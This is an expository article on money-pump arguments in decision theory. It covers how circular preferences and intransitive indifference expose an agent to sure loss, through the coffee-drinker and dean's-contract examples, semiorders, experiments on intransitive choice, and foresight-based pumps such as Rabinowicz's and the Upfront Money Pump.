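# Money-pump arguments for transitive preferences and the problem of indifference

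## What do transitivity, indifference and a money pump mean?

In decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses, a money-pump argument aims to show that some pattern of preferences is irrational. It describes a person with those preferences who accepts a series of trades and ends up paying for something they could have kept for nothing. Because the person's own preferences led to this outcome, the argument concludes that something must be wrong with those preferences.

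Philosophers and economists have used money pumps mostly to defend transitivity. This rule says, roughly, that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, should also rank A at least as high as C. Much of the theory of choice depends on it. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, noted that without transitivity, no assignment of numbers to a person's options can match the person's ranking. Transitivity is also one of the four axioms behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, set out to defend three of the axioms with money pumps and the fourth with something close to one.

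The classic money-pump argument supports only part of the rule that preferences should be transitive. It applies to people whose preferences run in a circle, but a person can also have intransitive preferences by being indifferent between some of the options. Mongin (2012) opens *The Extended Money Pump Argument* with this objection, writing that the classic argument "falls short of defending the transitivity of preference". We need a few definitions to see how far short it falls.

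### Preference, indifference and gaps

The basic relation is weak preference. X ≿ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Logicians usually start here for convenience, a convention that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) also follows, and define the other relations in terms of it:

- The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≿ B and it is not the case that B ≿ A.
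- The agent is indifferent between A and B, written A ~ B, when A ≿ B and B ≿ A.
- The agent has a preferential gap between A and B when neither A ≿ B nor B ≿ A.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent ranks at least one of them at least as high as the other.

An agent who is indifferent between two options ranks them as equal, while an agent with a gap does not rank them at all. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent has no strict preference to act on. Gustafsson illustrates the gap with someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange, and proposes a test in which a small bonus, say a penny, is added to the orange. If the person had ranked the fruits as exactly equal, they should now prefer the orange with the penny. If they could not compare the fruits, they may well still be unable to after the penny is added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy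 gives a more serious example of a person who cannot tell whether they would rather see the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

Most of the debate about transitivity assumes completeness, which means that any two options A and B stand in exactly one of three relations: A ≻ B, B ≻ A or A ~ B. We can therefore list every way that preferences can violate transitivity.

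### Three ways to break transitivity

Transitivity of weak preference is the rule that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Since each "at least as high as" may be a strict preference or a tie, this one rule contains several smaller ones:

- Strict-strict: if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z.
- Strict-indifferent: if X ≻ Y and Y ~ Z, then X ≻ Z. The mirror image, with the tie first, starts from X ~ Y and Y ≻ Z and likewise concludes that X ≻ Z.
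- Indifferent-indifferent: if X ~ Y and Y ~ Z, then X ~ Z.

Three options form three pairs. In each pair, a complete agent either prefers one option, prefers the other, or is indifferent, so there are 27 possible combinations. Thirteen are transitive. The other fourteen take only three forms if we ignore which option has which letter. In the names PPI and PII, each P stands for a strict preference and each I for an indifference.

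| Pattern | Form | Ways to fill it in | Strict-strict rule | Strict-indifferent rule | Indifferent-indifferent rule | Acyclicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cycle | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | 2 | broken | kept | kept | broken |
| PPI | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ~ C | 6 | broken | broken | kept | kept |
| PII | A ≻ B, B ~ C, A ~ C | 6 | kept | broken | broken | kept |

The table also shows which of the smaller rules imply which, given completeness. The strict-indifferent rule and its mirror image are equivalent, because each excludes only PPI and PII. Each therefore implies the indifferent-indifferent rule, which excludes only PII. Neither implies the strict-strict rule, because a strict cycle contains no ties and so cannot violate a rule about ties. The strict-strict rule does not exclude PII, because it applies only to two strict preferences in a row and PII contains just one. But the strict-strict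 and indifferent-indifferent rules together exclude all three patterns, so for complete preferences the pair is equivalent to transitivity as a whole.

Only the last column matters for money pumps. Acyclicity requires that strict preferences never lead back to where they started, so there can be no series X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ ≻ X₁. Every step in such a series must be strict. In PPI, the agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between C and A, so the preferences don't form a cycle. In PII, only one step is strict. Acyclicity therefore excludes only two of the fourteen intransitive triples.

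The term "cyclic preferences" can be ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for any loop of weak preferences that contains at least one strict preference, which includes all three patterns. Gustafsson calls the rule against these loops Strong Acyclicity and uses "acyclicity" for the narrower rule given above. The claim that money pumps refute cyclic preferences therefore depends on which kind of cycle the speaker means. "Strict cycle" always means the narrower kind.

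### A cup of coffee

One example of PII is simple enough to carry through the whole discussion. Suppose a drinker is choosing among three cups of coffee. Cup A has three lumps of sugar, cup B has one, and cup C has two. The drinker likes coffee sweet but can taste a difference only when two cups are at least two lumps apart, and cares about nothing except the taste. The drinker can tell A from B, and prefers A. The drinker cannot tell B from C, or C from A, and is indifferent in both cases:

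A ≻ B, B ~ C, A ~ C.

The example is Gustafsson's, adapted from a 1956 paper by Duncan Luce. It shows why Tversky's point about numbers holds for ties as well as for circles. The drinker ranks both A and B level with C, so all three must get the same number. But the drinker also prefers A to B, so A must get a higher number than B.

Very small changes in what the drinker cares about turn this pattern into the other two. Gustafsson also describes a drinker with the same palate who wants to cut down on sugar and so chooses the cup with less of it whenever two cups taste alike. That drinker prefers B to C and C to A, but still prefers A to B because A is noticeably sweeter, which makes a strict cycle. PPI arises if a doctor has told the drinker to stick to one lump, and the drinker respects the limit only when choosing between cups that taste the same. Cup B is within the limit and C is over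 it, so B ≻ C. Cups C and A are both over it and taste the same, so A ~ C. The drinker still prefers the taste of A to that of B, so A ≻ B.

The three drinkers taste exactly the same things, so it would be odd if the requirements of rationality ruled out one drinker's preferences but not the other two's. Yet the standard argument, at least as its inventors presented it, applies only to the drinker who is cutting down on sugar. Whether the original drinker's indifference is reasonable is debated in a separate literature.

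### The dean's three contracts

The idea that incoherent attitudes expose a person to sure loss goes back to Frank Ramsey, who applied it to bets in the 1920s. The first money pump for preferences appeared in Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), which credits Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with the inspiration. Gustafsson's retelling is easier to follow.

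A university offers a job candidate a choice of three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B because the higher rank is worth more to them than $500, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But they prefer C to A because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank.

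The candidate starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C. Because the candidate prefers B to C and A to B, the candidate then pays $20 to exchange C for B and another $20 to exchange B for A. The candidate now has contract A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean is about to offer C again.

In the 1955 version, a cynical department head charges a Mr. S. $25 for each swap between academic posts. Mr. S. pays to move from assistant to associate professor, then pays again to become a full professor. As he is leaving, the department head calls him back to offer the assistant professorship. The story ends before he completes the cycle, and Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant to show him paying for what he could have kept for free. Their main complaint was that he has no rational choice among the three posts. They held that a rational choice selects an option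 to which the chooser prefers no other, and for each post, Mr. S. prefers another.

Later writers have mostly read the story as one about exploitation, so they need to explain why the candidate would agree to pay a fee. The usual explanation relies on sourings. A souring of A, written A−, is the same option made certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, such as contract A minus $20. A sweetening, A+, is the same option made certainly better in one respect. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers A to B does so by some margin, so some souring of A is small enough to fit between them: A ≻ A− ≻ B. The pump then needs only one fee. The agent swaps A for C and C for B without charge, each time getting something they strictly prefer, and then gives up B for A−.

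The assumption rules out someone avoiding the pump by refusing to pay for anything. It can fail when even the smallest coin is too high a price, and Gustafsson suggests that the exploiter could then ask the person to accept a chance of losing the coin instead.

A pump that runs for many rounds requires stronger assumptions about the agent's preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version, a stamp collector pays 10 cents a swap. After two trades the collector holds stamp B and has paid 20 cents, and must then prefer holding stamp A and having paid 30. After five trades, they must prefer A at a total of 60 cents to B at 50. To keep trading, they must find each swap worth some fee, whatever they have already spent, and a person could reasonably lose interest as the bill grows. But one round is enough for the charge of irrationality. On Gustafsson's view, the agent is at fault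 for paying anything at all for something they could have kept.

It also doesn't matter that deans seldom behave like this. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they would force the agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Otherwise two people with the same preferences could differ in rationality merely because one of them met a crook. The agent must know in advance which offers are coming, since losing money to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. This condition is a problem for the simple pump, because a candidate who looks ahead may stop trading before completing the cycle.

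### From "intransitive" to "cyclic"

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, correctly calls the pump an argument for acyclicity. Other writers have been less careful. Tversky defined transitivity for "preference-or-indifference", that is, for weak preference. Near the end of the same paper, Tversky wrote that a person who violates transitivity "is acting, in effect, as a 'money-pump'", and gave the example of someone who prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. This example is a strict cycle, but Tversky's definition also excludes PPI and PII, which Tversky does not mention in the argument. Gustafsson cites the passage as an example of how writers often skip a key step.

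The slip did little damage to Tversky's own research, because subjects in the experiments with gambles had to pick one gamble from each pair and could not call a tie. Tversky inferred their preferences from how often they picked each gamble. Despite the money pump, Tversky doubted that people who choose intransitively are necessarily irrational. A rule of thumb that occasionally produces a cycle may still be an easy and accurate way to choose among complicated options, provided nobody has set up the choices to exploit it.

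Davidson and colleagues were more careful on this point than many later writers. They laid down separate axioms that strict preference is transitive and that equivalence in preference (their term for indifference) is transitive, along with a third that amounts to completeness. As the table shows, these are sufficient for full transitivity. They also defended the second axiom separately. Suppose a man regards each object in a long row as equal in value to the next, but thinks the first better than the last. They argued that he will exchange the first for the last "in a series of equal swaps", which is inconsistent with his believing the first to be better.

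No money changes hands in that argument, which depends entirely on the man's agreeing to swap things between which he is indifferent. The paper's first axiom excludes PPI, but neither argument covers it. Mr. S. has a strict cycle, and the row of equal swaps involves a chain of indifferences.

Unlike the candidate in the dean's office, the coffee drinker must be willing to swap equally ranked options for the pump to work. Suppose the drinker holds cup A, with its three lumps. Someone offers to swap A for C for free, then C for B for free, and finally B for A−, which is three lumps again, less a small fee. A drinker who agrees each time ends up paying for the cup they started with. Only the last exchange follows from the drinker's preferences. In each of the first two, the drinker is indifferent between the cups and may accept or refuse.

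Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing when rationality requires the agent, given their preferences, to go along at every step, and non-forcing when no step is irrational but at least one is optional. The dean's offers are forcing, at least for a candidate who takes them one at a time, while the coffee offers are non-forcing. A non-forcing pump is a poor way to make money, since the victim may stop at any optional step and the exploiter may have exchanged cups without collecting a fee. It is harder to say how much such a pump proves about the victim's rationality, and much of the later literature is about that question.

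### Three things called dominance

Writers often use the word "dominance" to explain why being money-pumped is bad, and they mean three different things by it.

The dean's victim could have had contract A but ends up with contract A minus $60, which is worse in one respect and better in none. This is a dominated result, and it is hard to defend.

Being dispreferred is a weaker condition than being dominated. A result is dispreferred if the agent likes it strictly less than something else they could have had, whether or not it is worse in every respect. A candidate who leaves with the associate professorship when the full professorship was on offer has a dispreferred result, but not a dominated one, because the associate professorship pays $500 more. When all three options are available, someone with a strict cycle cannot avoid a dispreferred result, because whichever contract they take, they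 prefer another. They can still avoid a dominated result by keeping A and refusing to trade, which is one reason the fee matters to the argument.

Gustafsson sets a stricter condition for exploitation. The agent must end up with A− when they would have kept A by turning down every offer. It isn't enough that some other course of action would have led to A, because in some cases with infinitely many offers, even people with plainly rational preferences can finish with less than they might have had. An argument that used the weaker condition would wrongly imply that these people are irrational too.

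Statewise dominance is something else again. It is a rule about preferences between lotteries, and nobody needs to trade anything for it to apply. A lottery here is a gamble whose prize depends on which of several possible states of the world turns out to be the actual one. The rule compares two lotteries state by state. If the agent ranks the first lottery's prize at least as high as the second's in every state, and strictly higher in some state that has a positive probability, then the agent must strictly prefer the first lottery. (The states have to be independent of the choice. The rule is not meant for cases where picking a lottery alters the odds.)

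A coffee drinker can choose between two tickets whose prizes depend on a coin toss. The first gives cup A on heads and cup C on tails, and the second gives cup B on heads and cup A on tails. The drinker prefers the first ticket's prize on heads, since A ≻ B, and is indifferent between the prizes on tails, since C ~ A. Statewise dominance therefore requires the drinker to prefer the first ticket.

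Mongin contrasts this rule with a weaker one, which applies only when the first lottery has the strictly better prize in every state. Mongin judges that everyone accepts only the weaker rule. The stronger one is fairly widely accepted but has met objections in game theory, where players who apply it repeatedly sometimes discard very natural solutions. The weaker rule doesn't apply to the two coffee tickets, because they tie on tails. A drinker who accepted only the weaker rule could rank the tickets equally, or even prefer the second.

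## Why would a reasonable person have intransitive indifference?

The coffee drinker is indifferent between some cups because of a limited palate, and everyone has limits of this kind. The economist W. E. Armstrong argued in papers from 1939 onward that these limits make indifference intransitive, since people cannot detect very small differences in value. People can also be indifferent between options they can easily tell apart, because the options differ in several ways at once.

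### Differences too small to notice

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, formalized the idea of limited discrimination. In Luce's example, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, ranging from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. The person cannot tell any cup from the next and so is indifferent between neighbours, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

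Psychologists call the smallest difference a person can detect the just-noticeable difference. If this difference is greater than zero, indifference cannot be transitive. *Weighted Utilitarianism Edgeworth and the Market* therefore treats the standard model of choice as an idealization that sets the just-noticeable difference to zero.

In the standard model, options that tie with each other form a single class, which economists draw as an indifference curve. Luce replaced this picture with a structure called a semiorder, which has four axioms:

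- For any two options, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent, and only one of these holds.
- Every option ties with itself.
- If W ≻ X, X ~ Y and Y ≻ Z, then W ≻ Z.
- If W ≻ X and X ≻ Y, then an option that ties with X cannot also tie with both W and Y.

The last two axioms make more sense in terms of numbers. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that, for any finite set of options, preferences form a semiorder exactly when we can give each option a score u such that

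x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + 1.

The agent prefers one option to another if its score is more than 1 higher, and is indifferent if the scores differ by 1 or less. The third axiom holds because W leads X by more than 1, Y can lead X by at most 1, and Y leads Z by more than 1, so W leads Z by more than 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The fourth holds because W leads Y by more than 2, so no option can be within 1 of both.

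The threshold of 1 is only a choice of unit. A fixed threshold is compatible with Weber's law, under which the just-noticeable difference grows in proportion to the stimulus. For example, a threshold of 10 percent is a fixed distance on a logarithmic scale. Luce also allowed the threshold to vary along the scale, but this more general version produces no new patterns of preference.

For the coffee drinker, let each extra lump of sugar add 0.6 to the score. Cup B, with one lump, scores 0. Cup C, with two, scores 0.6, and cup A, with three, scores 1.2. A leads B by 1.2, so the drinker prefers A to B. The other two gaps are only 0.6, so the drinker is indifferent between A and C and between C and B, which makes the pattern PII. The earlier objection that no numbers could fit these preferences depends on tied options having equal numbers, which Luce's scores do not require.

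A semiorder cannot produce PPI. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then u(A) > u(B) + 1 and u(B) > u(C) + 1, so u(A) > u(C) + 2, and the agent must prefer A to C rather than being indifferent. The same calculation rules out strict cycles. A limited palate can therefore explain only one of the three intransitive patterns, the one furthest from what the classic money pump covers.

### A dollar that doesn't break the tie

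Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a free trip to Florida and a free trip to California. The traveller would rather have California plus $1 than California alone, but is still indifferent between California plus $1 and Florida. Writers usually trace the example to a 1961 book by the psychologist Frank Restle.

With California plus $1 as A, California as B and Florida as C, the pattern is PII again. This time, though, the traveller has no difficulty noticing the dollar. The two trips differ in scenery, climate and much else, and the traveller's sense of how these things balance is too rough for one dollar to tip it. (On another reading, the traveller has a preferential gap between the trips and not a tie.)

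Luce's scores fit these three options but fail once we add a fourth, Florida plus $1. The traveller prefers Florida plus $1 to Florida, is indifferent between Florida and California plus $1, and prefers California plus $1 to California. By Luce's third axiom, they must then prefer Florida plus $1 to California. But adding a dollar to California doesn't make the traveller prefer it to Florida, so adding a dollar to Florida presumably doesn't make them prefer it to California. The scores fail because they put everything on a single scale, so a dollar that is worth more than the threshold when the traveller compares two California trips must be worth just as much when they compare California with Florida.

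The two examples have the same form but different causes. The coffee drinker misses a difference along one dimension, while the traveller sees every difference but cannot weigh them precisely.

### When a second consideration decides the close cases

An agent who ignores small differences on one dimension can use a second dimension to break the resulting ties. Tversky described an employer who cares far more about applicants' intelligence than about their experience, but knows that intelligence scores are unreliable. The employer picks the applicant with the higher intelligence score if the two scores differ by more than some amount ε, and otherwise picks the more experienced one.

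| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

Applicants x and y are too close in intelligence for the difference to matter, so the employer picks x, who has more experience. The employer picks y over z for the same reason. But z is more intelligent than x by 2ε, which is enough to matter, so the employer picks z over x, and the three strict preferences form a cycle.

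On intelligence alone, these applicants form a PII pattern, since z is ahead of x, and y is level with both. Experience then breaks both ties, putting x ahead of y and y ahead of z, which completes a cycle. The drinker who is cutting down on sugar has a cycle for the same reason. If the second consideration breaks only one of the ties in the direction of a cycle, as the doctor's limit of one lump does, the result is PPI.

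A sharp cut-off like the employer's isn't essential. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) describes Fred choosing lunch. Fred prefers a $4 plate of spaghetti to a $2 slice of pizza, and a $6 saltimbocca to the spaghetti, because each time the food is much better and the extra $2 hardly matters. But an extra $4 does matter, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca. Baumann assigns each step up in taste a value of 0.3, while paying $2 more subtracts only 0.001, for a net gain of 0.299. Switching from the saltimbocca to the pizza loses 0.6 in taste but gains 0.799 in money, for a net gain of 0.199.

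Tversky proved when preferences of this kind are transitive. Suppose an agent takes the difference between two options on each dimension, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage using some continuous, increasing function, and adds up the results. With one dimension, the preferences are always transitive. With two, they are transitive only if the two functions are the same apart from a change of scale. With three or more, they are transitive only if every function is linear, so that doubling a difference doubles its weight. Fred fails the condition for two dimensions because doubling the difference in taste doubles its weight, while doubling the difference in price multiplies its weight by 799.

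Baumann argues that Fred is not irrational, because the cycle results from caring about more than one thing and not weighing differences in proportion to their size, which are both ordinary features of choice. Tversky's conditions are strict enough that many people who compare options one dimension at a time will violate them in some cases. That makes such preferences understandable, but a common procedure can still be a poor guide to what someone wants.

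### Do people actually choose this way?

Tversky tested the prediction with five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before but had a slightly higher chance of winning, ending with $4.00 at 11/24. The average winnings rose along the series from $1.46 to $1.83. Tversky showed each gamble on a card, with the prize in figures but the chance of winning only as a shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbours and the better chance when comparing gambles far apart in the series.

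Tversky screened eighteen Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One subject chose each gamble over the next in 75 to 85 percent of trials, but chose the first over the last in only 15 percent. Weak stochastic transitivity is the hypothesis that someone who picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also picks x over z at least half the time. Tversky rejected this hypothesis for five of the eight subjects.

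The subjects had not noticed that their choices were intransitive. In a second experiment, subjects chose between college applicants instead of gambles. One of them, on seeing the record of their own choices, said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." When Tversky explained the rule that would produce such choices, the same person called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

Later researchers have disputed how many of the eight were really intransitive. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test, and their corrected version left only one significant violation. In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues used a more accurate version of the test and found three. They also cite a 2014 Bayesian analysis by Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober that found strong evidence against weak stochastic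 transitivity for six of the eight.

In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a deeper objection in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They argued that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even when her ranking is transitive at every moment. In their example, an academic always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of three places is ABC on one day, BCA on another and CAB on the third. Over time she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

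They proposed a different test. If P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, then anyone who always has some transitive strict ranking must satisfy

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The academic only just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's eight subjects, they found one clear violation. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, using three sets of gambles. Only one student violated the condition significantly, in two of the sets.

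In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) tried to separate real cycles from noise by looking at how long people take to choose. People tend to decide slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when they make the most mistakes. If cycles were mostly mistakes, they should contain some slow choices. In two existing datasets, 54 and 90 percent of the cycles in majority choices contained only fast choices. The typical cycle was a series of small trade-offs that people accepted one at a time and then reversed when they faced the total.

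Cycles are probably real, but they may be rare outside choices that researchers design to produce them. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, estimated violations of transitivity at about 3 percent in a study of 220 people. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any rule like the employer's. Even if Tversky's original test had been correct, his five out of eight would not be a rate for people in general, because he picked those eight for their tendency to cycle.

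None of this directly concerns intransitive indifference, because Tversky and most later experimenters did not let people report a tie. In a related study, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober did let people say they were indifferent, and found that a model in which both preference and indifference are transitive could account for the answers. Someone who reliably gave the coffee drinker's three answers would not fit that model. The finding is some evidence against stable intransitive indifference in the choices they studied, but not in choices between cups that people cannot tell apart.

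### The self-torturer

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a case that combines an undetectable difference with a reward. A person wears a device that delivers a continuous electric current, controlled by a dial with settings from 0 to 1,000. Beforehand, they try all the settings and find that neighbouring ones feel the same, though settings far apart feel different. Then, once a week, they may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but they can never turn it back.

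At every setting, it seems reasonable to take the money, since the next setting feels no worse. But at 1,000 the pain is so terrible that the person would return all $10 million to go back to 0. If they care only about comfort and money, they prefer 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but prefer 0 to 1,000. Judged by comfort alone, each setting ties with the next. The money breaks every tie in favor of the higher setting, producing a strict cycle of 1,001 settings. Quinn thought these preferences entirely natural.

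Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reply that the description is self-contradictory. Suppose the person records how they feel many times at each setting, using terms such as "no discomfort" and "great pain". On Voorhoeve and Binmore's definition, two settings feel the same if the person reports each level of discomfort equally often at both. If every pair of neighbouring settings felt the same in this sense, setting 1,000 would feel the same as setting 0, which is false, so at least one pair must feel different.

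This doesn't require unlimited powers of perception. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts is very coarse, but if we raise the voltage in tiny steps, one of them will still change the display from 0 to 1. Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that any two neighbouring settings may be indistinguishable when the person switches back and forth between those two. That is consistent with a change somewhere along the full series, because how a current feels can depend on what came before it.

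On their account, the person should think of each setting as a sum of money together with a set of probabilities. Setting 10 might bring $100,000 and an 18 percent chance of slight discomfort at any given time, and setting 11 might bring $110,000 and a 19 percent chance. The person then has to judge whether an extra $10,000 is worth one more percentage point of risk, and it need not be worth it at every step.

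Erik Carlson had already revised the case to allow for this. In his version, some steps hurt slightly more, but so slightly that $10,000 always seems worth it. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that the person now reasons like Tversky's employer, ignoring the difference in pain whenever two settings are similar. They consider this a sensible shortcut in ordinary life, where its weakness rarely causes problems, but a mistake here. They suggest comparing each setting with a distant one. The person might need $60,000 to stay at 0 instead of moving to 11, but be willing to pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 instead of moving to 749. Setting 11 is then better than 749. This method gives every setting a price, and ranking settings by price is always transitive.

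Their first reply succeeds against the claim that no step makes any difference. The second is less conclusive because it depends on trusting comparisons between distant settings more than comparisons between neighbours. Baumann holds that an option has no value apart from its comparison with others, and someone who agrees could ask why comparisons with setting 0 should take priority. Voorhoeve and Binmore recommend trying several baselines and revising any judgements that conflict, which is good advice for someone who already thinks the preferences ought to be transitive. They also have a less circular reason, which is that the small increases in pain add up, and a method that ignores every one of them leaves out something the person cares about a great deal.

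### Telling A from C by way of B

The coffee drinker can make a similar correction. A and C taste alike when the drinker compares them directly, but A is noticeably sweeter than B and C is not, so the drinker can infer that A is sweeter than C. A is also noticeably sweeter than B but not than C, so C must be sweeter than B. It seems, then, that a drinker who likes sweet coffee should prefer A to C and C to B. Those preferences are transitive, and the original indifference was just a failure to use the available evidence.

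In one version of this objection, the middle option must rank between the other two. Baumann replies that this version denies the ties the example assumes and begs the question by presupposing transitivity. That reply works if the only reason for ranking C in the middle is that preferences must be transitive. But the drinker can use B as a measuring instrument, much as someone might use a scale to compare two parcels that feel equally heavy. The drinker then learns a fact about sweetness without needing any rule about preferences. A drinker in a money pump also knows all the offers in advance, so they can make the comparison before the first trade.

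Whether the fact matters depends on what the drinker wants. Someone who wants the sweeter cup has a reason to choose A over C. But someone who cares only about differences they can taste directly has learned that the cups differ, not that they care about the difference.

Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. A and B are different outcomes under this rule, since the drinker may rationally prefer one to the other. If rationality required indifference both between A and C and between C and B, all three cups would count as the same outcome. So indifference must be optional in at least one of those pairs. But optional indifference need not be a mistake, because a person who is permitted to have a preference may also be permitted not to have one.

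The objection is much weaker against the traveller. Comparing California plus $1 and Florida with plain California shows that the two options differ, but the traveller already knew that. The comparison doesn't indicate which is better because the trips, unlike the cups, don't differ only in the amount of a single thing. The traveller could still be wrong to be indifferent, but showing that would take another argument.

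## Can someone who sees the trades coming still be pumped?

The candidate in the dean's office paid $60 for nothing because they judged each offer as if it were the last, which is called myopic choice. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that someone who knows the offers in advance may foresee the loss and refuse to trade. Defenders of the money-pump argument have responded by rearranging the offers.

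The candidate prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate professorship (B), B to the assistant professorship (C), and C to A. Suppose the dean charges only for a return to A, and the fee is $20. A− is contract A less $20. The candidate still prefers A− to B, and C to A−.

### Why foresight defeats the simple pump

Backward induction means predicting what one would choose at the last step and reasoning back from there to the first. In the simple pump, the dean offers C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, and any refusal ends the trading. A candidate who uses backward induction reasons as follows:

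1. At the third offer, I would have B and could get A−. I prefer A−, so I would accept.
2. At the second offer, I would have C. Accepting B would lead me on to A−, so my real choice would be between A− and C. I prefer C, so I would refuse.
3. At the first offer, I have A. Accepting would get me C, and I would stop there. I prefer C to A, so I accept.

The candidate trades once, stops at C and pays nothing. They prefer B to C, but they know they wouldn't stop at B.

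This reasoning relies on separability, the principle that which choices are rational at a point depends only on what can still be reached from it. At the third offer, the candidate compares B with A− and ignores the earlier chance to keep A for free.

Someone can have a goal in mind and still lose money. Gustafsson considers a "naive" chooser, who aims for a final result without asking whether they will stick to the plan. Someone with a strict cycle has no favorite among the three contracts, so they need some other rule for choosing a goal. One such rule excludes an option only if the agent prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything that option beats. This excludes A−, because the candidate prefers A both to A− and to B, the only contract that A− beats. The rule allows A, B and C, so a naive candidate may aim for B. Once they have B, the only remaining choice is between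 B and A−. They prefer A−, so they pay the fee to trade.

### A dean who repeats the offer

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) found a way to exploit people who use backward induction. The dean makes at most three offers, but a refusal no longer ends the trading, because the dean repeats the offer. Each time, the dean offers C to someone who has A, B to someone who has C, and A− to someone who has B.

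Whatever the candidate has at the third offer, they prefer what the dean is offering, so they will accept. The first two decisions therefore settle the result:

| First offer | Second offer | Contract before the third offer | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | B | A− |
| Accept | Refuse | C | B |
| Refuse | Accept | C | B |
| Refuse | Refuse | A | C |

If the candidate accepts the first offer, the second decision is between A− and B, and they will accept again and end up with A−. If they refuse the first offer, the second decision is between B and C, and they will accept and end up with B. The first decision is therefore between A− and B. The candidate prefers A−, so they accept all three offers and pay $20 for the contract they started with, which they could have kept for free by refusing all three.

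The argument is weakest in what it assumes the candidate believes about their own future choices. If backward induction is right, refusing the first offer is irrational, but the candidate can see why only by predicting that they would choose rationally after refusing. Someone who has just made an irrational choice may have good reason to doubt that they will choose rationally next time.

Gustafsson shows how such doubts can defeat the argument. Suppose the candidate expects that if they accepted the first offer, they would foolishly refuse the next two and end up with C, but that if they refused it, they would choose sensibly and get B. They prefer B to C, so they should refuse the first offer. Accepting would then be irrational, and the foolish choices they predicted would only follow an irrational one. To rule out these expectations, we would have to insist that a rational person keeps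 trusting their own judgement after it has failed.

Rabinowicz replied that in such a short series, someone firmly committed to backward induction could dismiss an earlier lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, answers that this doesn't help with people who are less confident in their own rationality or have reason to think that isolated mistakes are unlikely. A candidate who has refused twice would have to attribute both refusals to isolated mistakes, which would be quite a coincidence. The candidate might more reasonably conclude that they are prone to choosing badly.

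### Paying before any trade

Rabinowicz soon found a sequence of trades that avoids the problem. In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001), the agent starts with A and can swap it for B, then B for C, then C for A+, which is A plus some money. The agent prefers C to A+, so they would keep C at the last step. Foreseeing this, they would keep B at the second step, since they prefer it to C, and keep A at the first, since they prefer it to B. They miss a sure gain by ending up with A when they could have had A+, but nobody profits at their expense. Rabinowicz thought at the time that exploiting the agent would require the disputed assumption about trust.

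It does not. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, reversed the order of the offers so that the agent can pay at the start. In their Upfront Money Pump, accepting any offer ends the trading, and refusing leads to the next one. The candidate starts with contract A, and the dean announces three offers:

1. Pay $20 and keep contract A, which means taking A−, or go on.
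2. Swap A for B, or go on.
3. Swap A for C, or keep A.

At the third offer, the candidate would take C because they prefer it to A. (Someone indifferent between C and A could refuse.) The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first is then a choice between A− and B. They prefer A−, so they give the dean $20 for nothing. If they had refused all three offers, they would have kept both the contract and the money.

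Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, so the candidate never has to trust their own judgement after an irrational choice. They only need to remain rational, and expect to remain rational, at points they can reach by choosing rationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove this by contradiction.

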